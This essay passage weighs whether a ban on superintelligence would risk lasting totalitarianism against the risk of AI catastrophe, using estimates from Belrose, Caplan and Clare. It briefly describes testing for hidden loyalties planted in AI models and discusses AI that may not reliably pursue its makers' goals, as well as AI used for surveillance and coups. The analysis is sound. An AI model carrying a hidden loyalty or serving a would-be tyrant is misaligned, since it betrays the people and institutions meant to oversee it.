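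Open models also do only so much to equalize power, because the number of copies someone can run depends on how much computing power they have. If OpenAI and a citizen with a top gaming card had the same model, and it fit on the card, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could run about 17 million copies for each one the citizen could run. Millions of citizens could pool their cards, and the leading developers seem to have less than half of the world's AI chips. But the largest chip owners could still run far more AI workers than nearly anyone who opposed them.

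Governments also might not let superintelligence spread. If every small group could use it to make a pathogen, it would be a Type 1 danger, and governments would want to seize the strongest systems. The Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models in June over a much smaller danger. Widely dispersed superintelligence might therefore last only until the first major attack, or until officials feared one. The critics' argument is stronger for AI somewhat below that level, which is useful to citizens but doesn't let them destroy cities.

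### A ban that exempts its enforcers

A stronger argument from critics is that a government might exempt itself from the ban. If it stopped every company and foreign rival but allowed its own intelligence agency to continue, it would have a legal monopoly on advanced AI, which would be worse for liberty than a race among ten companies.

Governments tend to make such exceptions. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* found that Britain exempts its intelligence agencies from many of its AI rules. The agencies appear to use AI to map people's relationships, predict their movements and choose targets, almost entirely in secret. The nuclear regime makes similar exceptions for the most powerful states.

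MIRI's treaty sets the same training limits for the American and Chinese governments as for anyone else, so on paper it avoids this problem. In practice, inspectors would have less access to intelligence agencies' data centers, and a government could cheat there. In a race, that government might be a few months ahead of several rivals, but under a ban the others would have stopped, so its lead would grow until it was caught. A secret project would have fewer chips and researchers than today's companies, which would slow it down, but a ban that failed to detect it could still produce the kind of tyrant that MIRI wants to prevent.

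Lifting the ban could itself concentrate power. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously as one possible condition for lifting restrictions, and whoever ran that project might control the first superintelligence. The researchers suggest that leaders could also require progress on concentrated power before any restart, but don't say how to judge that progress. The conditions in the 2025 open letter are less specific. They are scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in", according to the text Liron Shapira read out that November while hosting a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball. The public could make shared control a condition of its support, but the letter does not require it.

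### What existing models can already do

A ban would leave governments with the AI they have now, which is good enough for a great deal of spying. People speak roughly 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. If a model could process a million tokens for ten cents, it could process everything a person said in a year for about 77 cents. Doing this for everyone in the United States would cost about $260 million a year, less than some fighter jet programs cost in a month. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost more than analyzing the transcripts, work that once required large numbers of secret police.

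| What a ruler might want from AI | With the models of 2026 | Under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Read and sort everyone's messages | Affordable | Still possible |
| Follow faces and cars | Police already do it | Still possible |
| Replace analysts and clerks | Partly | Little further progress if the research ban works |
| Replace soldiers and police | Not yet | Possible if specialized AI is enough |
| Outmaneuver every other government | No | Impossible unless someone cheats or has an exemption |

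Agencies enforcing the ban would have a lawful reason to use these tools, for example to search AI users' questions for forbidden research, and might find other uses for them. Governments would still be able to monitor people closely under the ban. But for the time being they would need people to make arrests, guard prisons and fire on crowds, and those people could refuse. If the greatest danger comes from AI that replaces these people, a ban could preserve the most important restraint on rulers even though it would do nothing for privacy.

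But that restraint might not survive. Scher and colleagues would still allow AI made for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars. An armed drone that recognizes faces and flies itself may not need anything close to superintelligence either. Unless the treaty or some other law covered such weapons, a government could replace many of its soldiers with them while complying with the ban.

### Findings that would favor one side

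The gap between the leading developer and its followers is the easiest thing to measure. If it grows from months to years as AI takes over more research, one company or state could gain a lasting advantage, and the argument that a ban protects liberty becomes much stronger. If the gap stays at a few months even after AI does most of the work, critics of a ban will have good reason to trust competition to keep power dispersed. The comparison has to include unreleased models that companies use internally, because an insider planning a coup would use those.

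Researchers could also test whether hidden loyalties in AI models can be detected. One team would plant them in some models, and another would look for them without knowing which models had them. If the second team often missed them, that would suggest a few company employees could threaten a democracy. If it found them reliably, Davidson and colleagues' remedies would look sufficient, at least against coups that rely on hidden loyalties.

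The terms that Washington and Beijing accept in negotiations would be better evidence on this question than any theory. If they insisted on exempting military and intelligence data centers, a ban would probably concentrate power more than competition does. If they accepted equal limits and let inspectors check those sites, critics would have much less reason to fear a government monopoly.

The use of AI by armies and police forces will also provide evidence. If they can replace most of their people with specialized AI trained below the treaty's limits, a ban on superintelligence would do little to keep rulers dependent on human cooperation, and its monitoring powers would add to the danger. If robots still need thousands of willing operators and mechanics until AI is close to superintelligent, the ban would protect citizens from their own governments as well as from the AI.

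## Permanent totalitarianism weighed against AI catastrophe

The objection's last premise is that the harm from a ban would rival the harm it averts. Even if a ban carried some risk of permanent tyranny, it could still be the better choice if it reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe enough.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) treats both outcomes as existential catastrophes, meaning losses of humanity's potential. He lists three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilization with no recovery, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". He also divides dystopias by whether nobody, some people, or nearly everyone wants them. Totalitarian lock-in, a totalitarian order stable enough to last for a very long time or forever, would usually be the kind that some people want and impose on the rest.

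### How past totalitarian regimes ended

Even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely survived more than a few decades, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024). The economist Bryan Caplan tried to explain why in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008).

Nazi Germany lost a war, but Hitler had no serious opponents at home. Caplan thinks he would have stayed in power for life if he had listened to his generals and been less aggressive abroad.

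Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors changed course. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin had and released most of the slave laborers. By the 1980s the Soviet leadership had trouble finding a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over, and in 1985 it chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms grew beyond his control. In China, Deng Xiaoping soon returned farming to private hands in all but name. Caplan denies that these systems changed because they had become unworkable. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and the reforms came when conditions were comparatively good.

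He thinks the new leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut off contact with the outside world, as Albania did, but it learns less and falls behind its rivals, who may eventually be able to overthrow it at little risk. Totalitarian rulers therefore have to choose between exposing their successors to foreign ideas and becoming weak.

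Regimes also fall when their own forces stop defending them. In December 1989 the Romanian army changed sides during an uprising, and three days later soldiers shot the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu.

None of these causes is certain to work. North Korea has lasted 78 years beside a much richer and freer neighbor and has twice passed power from father to son.

### How lock-in could become possible

A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no freer countries to make its officials doubt the system. Caplan adds that it could survive stagnation, and that stagnation might make it safer, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid all change that threatens the regime". A few totalitarian blocs could achieve much the same result, as long as none of them liberalized.

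New technology might solve the succession problem. Caplan's examples are drugs that make people docile, brain scans or genetic tests that keep skeptics out of the ruling party, and treatments that stop leaders from aging. He did not expect better surveillance to make much difference, because the greatest danger to a regime came from officials who hid their doubts. That was reasonable for the cameras of 2008, but the AI that Amodei describes could identify people who had never voiced their disagreement.

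Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that lock-in is possible in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It need not be superintelligent. Their argument has three steps.

First, rulers could store their values in AI systems and keep copies in many places. If random damage affected 1 percent of the copies, a majority vote among three copies would be wrong about once in 3,400 times, and a vote among five about once in 100,000.

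Second, rulers could keep the AI systems loyal by testing them in simulated crises and often resetting them to an earlier, trusted state. For important decisions, they could ask fresh copies of the original systems what they would do. If an argument kept changing the systems' views, the rulers could forbid anyone to study it.

Third, loyal AI could replace the soldiers, officials and workers on whom rulers now depend, and could watch everyone else. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing speed of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Renting that much computing to watch each person on earth would have cost about seven times the world's economic output. If the price of computing fell by a factor of 1.3 each year, the cost would drop to 1 percent of 2022 output in about 25 years. Finnveden and colleagues think far less surveillance would probably be enough.

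They consider the first and third steps solid and the second less certain, since nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Copying also doesn't protect against a flaw in the original, because every copy would share it. They conclude that a world government with such AI could last for at least millions of years, but say little about how likely this is.

Their argument complicates the case against a ban, because the AI that would make a tyranny permanent is close to what MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent. Rulers who seized power through the treaty and then obeyed its limits would still depend on people who could grow old, lose faith or change sides. To make their rule permanent, they would probably have to break the ban, and they might well do so, since they would control the chips and the inspectors. A ban on superintelligence alone would offer less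 protection if it left human-level AI legal.

### Comparing the two risks

The comparison needs three quantities: how much a ban would lower the probability of AI catastrophe, how much it would raise the probability of lasting tyranny, and how bad the tyranny would be relative to the catastrophe. If the last of these is k, then on these two risks alone a ban is better when

fall in catastrophe risk > k × rise in tyranny risk

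With k = 1, tyranny is as bad as catastrophe, and a ban is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more percentage points than it raises the risk of tyranny. The formula leaves out everything else, including the medical advances that a ban might delay.

Suppose a ban lowered the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and raised the risk of tyranny by 5. It would be the better choice unless tyranny was more than twice as bad as catastrophe. If the ban instead made tyranny less likely, perhaps by keeping a few people from controlling the first superintelligence, it would be the better choice no matter how much worse tyranny was than catastrophe, and the people who feared tyranny most would have the most reason to support it.

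### Belrose's estimates

In September 2023 comments under her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose put the risk of existential catastrophe from a technical failure to align AI with human intentions at 1 to 2 percent. She put the chance of tyranny at roughly 30 to 40 percent if efforts to enforce a global pause succeeded.

If a ban eliminated the risk of catastrophe completely, and there were no risk of tyranny without a ban, the midpoints of her ranges imply that it would remove 1.5 points of catastrophe risk and add 35 points of tyranny risk. The ban would then do more harm than good if k exceeded about 0.04, which means if tyranny were more than about a twenty-third as bad as catastrophe. Using the ends of her ranges most favorable to a ban raises that threshold to about 0.07.

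Most supporters of a ban would dispute the first number. In another comment, Belrose said that a pause achieves less if AI is easy to align, so its side effects matter more. But a higher estimate of the danger would not settle the matter alone. With a 10 percent risk of extinction, a figure that Scher and colleagues attribute to many experts, the threshold would rise only to about 0.29. At k = 1, a ban that added 35 percentage points of tyranny risk would be worthwhile only if it removed more than 35 points of catastrophe risk. MIRI, which thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome of building superintelligence with present methods, could accept that trade, but many other supporters of a ban could not.

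David Manheim, another participant in the debate, objected to the second number. He asked whether Belrose meant a new international body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with mutual inspections, and added that governments had mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a global tyranny. Belrose replied that ordinary treaties had some chance of working, but that a successful pause would very likely need global governance, and she expected tyranny to arise mainly that way. Her 30 to 40 percent is therefore mostly an estimate of the risk from something close to a world government. Someone who thinks a treaty could work should use a much lower number.

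Her low estimate of catastrophe also makes it harder to assume that there would be no risk of tyranny without a ban, because if developers can easily make AI do what they want, dictators can too. But with her other numbers, the risk of tyranny without a ban would have to exceed 33.5 percent for the ban to be the better choice at k = 1.

### Other published probabilities

Caplan gave a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He lowered the figure to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 percent if it fell to one. Assuming cheap genetic tests for personality became available, he put the risk at 3 percent if parents remained free to decide how to use them, and at 10 percent if governments extensively regulated their use.

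Both sides can use Caplan's figures. Treaty supporters can point out that an agreement between independent countries leaves their number unchanged, and he estimates that the risk is very low in that case. If a ban raised the chance of a single world government by 20 points, the risk of lasting tyranny would rise by about five points at most, as in the example above, where the ban was the better choice unless k exceeded 2. Even if a ban were certain to produce a world government, the risk of lasting tyranny would be 25 percent, which is below Belrose's range.

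Critics can reply that a treaty may expand into something more powerful. Caplan imagined governments joining a broad environmental treaty, pressing the remaining countries to join, and creating a global agency that gradually became a political union. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan answered that any world government would probably begin democratically, but if it later became totalitarian, no free countries would be left. The number of countries may also be a poor measure of the danger, because under MIRI's treaty the world would still have nearly 200, but two of them would make the most important decisions about AI.

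Stephen Clare, who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, is far less worried. David Althaus reports that Clare put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the world indefinitely at about one in 30,000. Althaus thinks such a regime is considerably more likely than that to control a significant part of humanity's future, though he says he hasn't thought much about it. On Clare's estimate, a ban that made permanent global totalitarianism a hundred times more likely would raise its probability by only about a third of a percentage point.

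The table combines these estimates.

| Basis for the numbers | Fall in catastrophe risk | Rise in tyranny risk | The ban wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose's midpoints | 1.5 points | 35 points | k is below 0.04 |
| 10 percent catastrophe risk, Belrose's tyranny risk | 10 points | 35 points | k is below 0.29 |
| 10 percent catastrophe risk, world government 20 points likelier, Caplan's figures | 10 points | 5 points | k is below 2 |
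| Belrose's catastrophe risk, Clare's tyranny risk times 100 | 1.5 points | 0.33 points | k is below 4.5 |
| Tyranny less likely under a ban | 10 points | −3 points | k has any value |

The estimates of tyranny risk are not directly comparable. Caplan estimated the risk of a regime that lasted a thousand years, Clare the risk of one that lasted indefinitely, and Belrose the risk only in a world where a ban had succeeded. The estimates still show that the comparison between totalitarianism and AI catastrophe depends at least as much on how a ban would work as on how dangerous AI is.

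### Whether permanent tyranny is worse than extinction

Caplan wrote that "perhaps an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction" and quoted the torturer in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who promises progress toward more pain. Under Ord's less extreme definition, a future with no value would be as bad as extinction but no worse.

One way to estimate k is to give extinction a value of 0 and a good future a value of 1. Let t be the value of life under tyranny on this scale, and let f be the share of humanity's future that the tyranny would take up. If a good future followed, then

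k = f(1 − t)

If a tyranny lasted forever and life under it had no value, k would be 1. It would reach 2 only if life under the tyranny were as bad as life in a good future would be good.

Some tyrannies might meet that condition, but most people in the worst regimes of the twentieth century still wanted to stay alive. Three-quarters of Cambodians survived the Khmer Rouge, and their lives afterward had value. A permanent regime might also need less violence than Stalin's. Caplan noted that rulers could get obedience without much brutality if drugs or genetic engineering made people docile, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Whether such a life would be worth living is a hard question, but it would not be Orwell's world of constant pain. The worst case is rulers who enjoy cruelty and have AI to do the work, since they would have no practical reason to keep their subjects healthy or productive.

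Tyranny would be worse than extinction only if it lasted for most of humanity's future and made life worse than not existing. That is possible, but people who oppose a ban by warning of permanent tyranny rarely argue for both conditions.

### Whether people could recover

People can recover from tyranny, as they have after past totalitarian regimes ended, but nobody can reverse extinction. This difference can matter more than how bad life under a tyranny would be.

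In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) supposed that humanity could survive another million years. A thousand-year tyranny would take up a thousandth of that time. Even if life under it were as bad as a good life is good, k would be only 0.002, and a ban would be much the better choice on Belrose's own numbers. Her estimates count against a ban only if she means a tyranny that lasts tens of thousands of years.

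This calculation gives future people the same weight as people alive today. Someone who cares mainly about the living would treat even a hundred-year tyranny as permanent, since probably nobody alive now would outlive it. For that person, k would depend on whether people would rather live under the tyranny or die. If most would rather live under it, k is below 1.

The historical record is evidence against permanent totalitarianism. A regime with a 2 percent chance of falling each year has even odds of lasting about 34 years. For even odds of lasting a thousand years, that yearly chance would have to drop to 0.07 percent, and for 43,000 years, to about 0.0016 percent. In a forum discussion titled *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, one participant thought most historians would find the idea far-fetched. Another replied that twentieth-century totalitarian governments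 had relied on new technology, such as radio, so future technology could make new kinds of regime possible.

Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could stabilize societies for billions of years, called his own discussion of this "pretty hand-wavy" in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*. *AGI and Lock-in* makes a more careful argument, but nobody can test it until the technology exists. Past regimes are a good guide to a world government only if it lacks loyal AI. A tyranny that grew out of a ban therefore looks more reversible than one with loyal AI, as long as its rulers obey the ban.

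### Using probabilities without data

There has never been a totalitarian world government or an extinction caused by AI, so nobody can check these estimates against past cases. Caplan still thought it better to state them. He wrote that if someone calls two risks serious, nobody can tell which one that person considers the greater threat without numbers, such as 2 percent for one and 0.1 percent for the other. He added that explicit estimates oblige people to revise their views consistently when new evidence appears. But he did not take his own estimate too seriously, and wrote on his Econlib blog (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

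Huemer calculated that a million more years at the present population would mean about 100 trillion lives, so even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives. Advocates of a ban sometimes use such arithmetic to justify drastic measures against unlikely dangers, but it applies equally to permanent tyranny, which would affect the same future lives. When both harms are permanent, the number of lives cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the probabilities and k.

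Suppose k were so large that any increase in the risk of tyranny outweighed everything else. Rejecting a ban also affects that risk, so the answer would depend on whether tyranny was more likely with a ban or without one. Even a difference of a millionth of a percentage point would decide it, and nobody can estimate the risks that precisely.

Conditional estimates are more useful than overall ones because people can check whether their conditions hold. Nobody can verify Caplan's overall estimate of 5 percent, but people can see whether a treaty leaves countries able to refuse its demands, expel inspectors and withdraw. If it doesn't, his higher conditional estimate becomes more relevant.

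Caplan also gave a reason to distrust high estimates of danger. He wrote that the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can prevent a disaster, and that few problems have proved as intolerable as they seemed at the time. He conceded that if humanity was doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. His warning is a good reason to examine claims about AI closely, but some alarms have been justified. For example, governments banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the ban did not lead to dictatorship.

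### A ban that fails

A ban that never took effect would do little harm or good. If Belrose's estimate of 30 to 40 percent applies only to a successful ban, a low chance of success reduces both the expected benefit and the risk of tyranny. The threshold for k stays the same, so the difficulty of making a ban work is not in itself a reason to prefer AI catastrophe.

A failed pause does change the comparison if it makes things worse. A pause in only some countries could move research to less cautious ones, and Belrose expected secret projects in the countries that had paused to be less careful about safety. Chips would also improve during a pause, so any sudden jump in AI when it ended would be larger. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, as she expected, it would be 16 times greater after ten years. A treaty that also restricted chips, as MIRI's would, should reduce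 this danger, but it would require more of the monitoring that critics fear.

In the worst case, a ban would bring both harms. Suppose a successful ban would lower the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, a failed one would raise it by five, and either would raise the risk of tyranny by five because governments would have built the monitoring system. At k = 1, the ban would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above two-thirds. At k = 0.5, that chance would have to be above one-half, and at k = 2, the ban would break even only if success were certain.

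A long ban would give officials more time to abuse their powers. If there was a 0.5 percent chance each year that they would turn the system into a lasting tyranny, the risk would be about 5 percent after ten years and 22 percent after 50. If most of the reduction in catastrophe risk came from safety work in the first decade, the later years would increase the risk of tyranny more than they reduced the risk of catastrophe. But if people needed 50 years to learn how to control superintelligence, ending the ban after ten might only postpone the catastrophe.

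Governments could limit the damage from a failed ban by making the most intrusive powers expire if the ban stopped working. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as failure, because officials who had just discovered a secret superintelligence project would be more likely to ask for more surveillance than to give any up.
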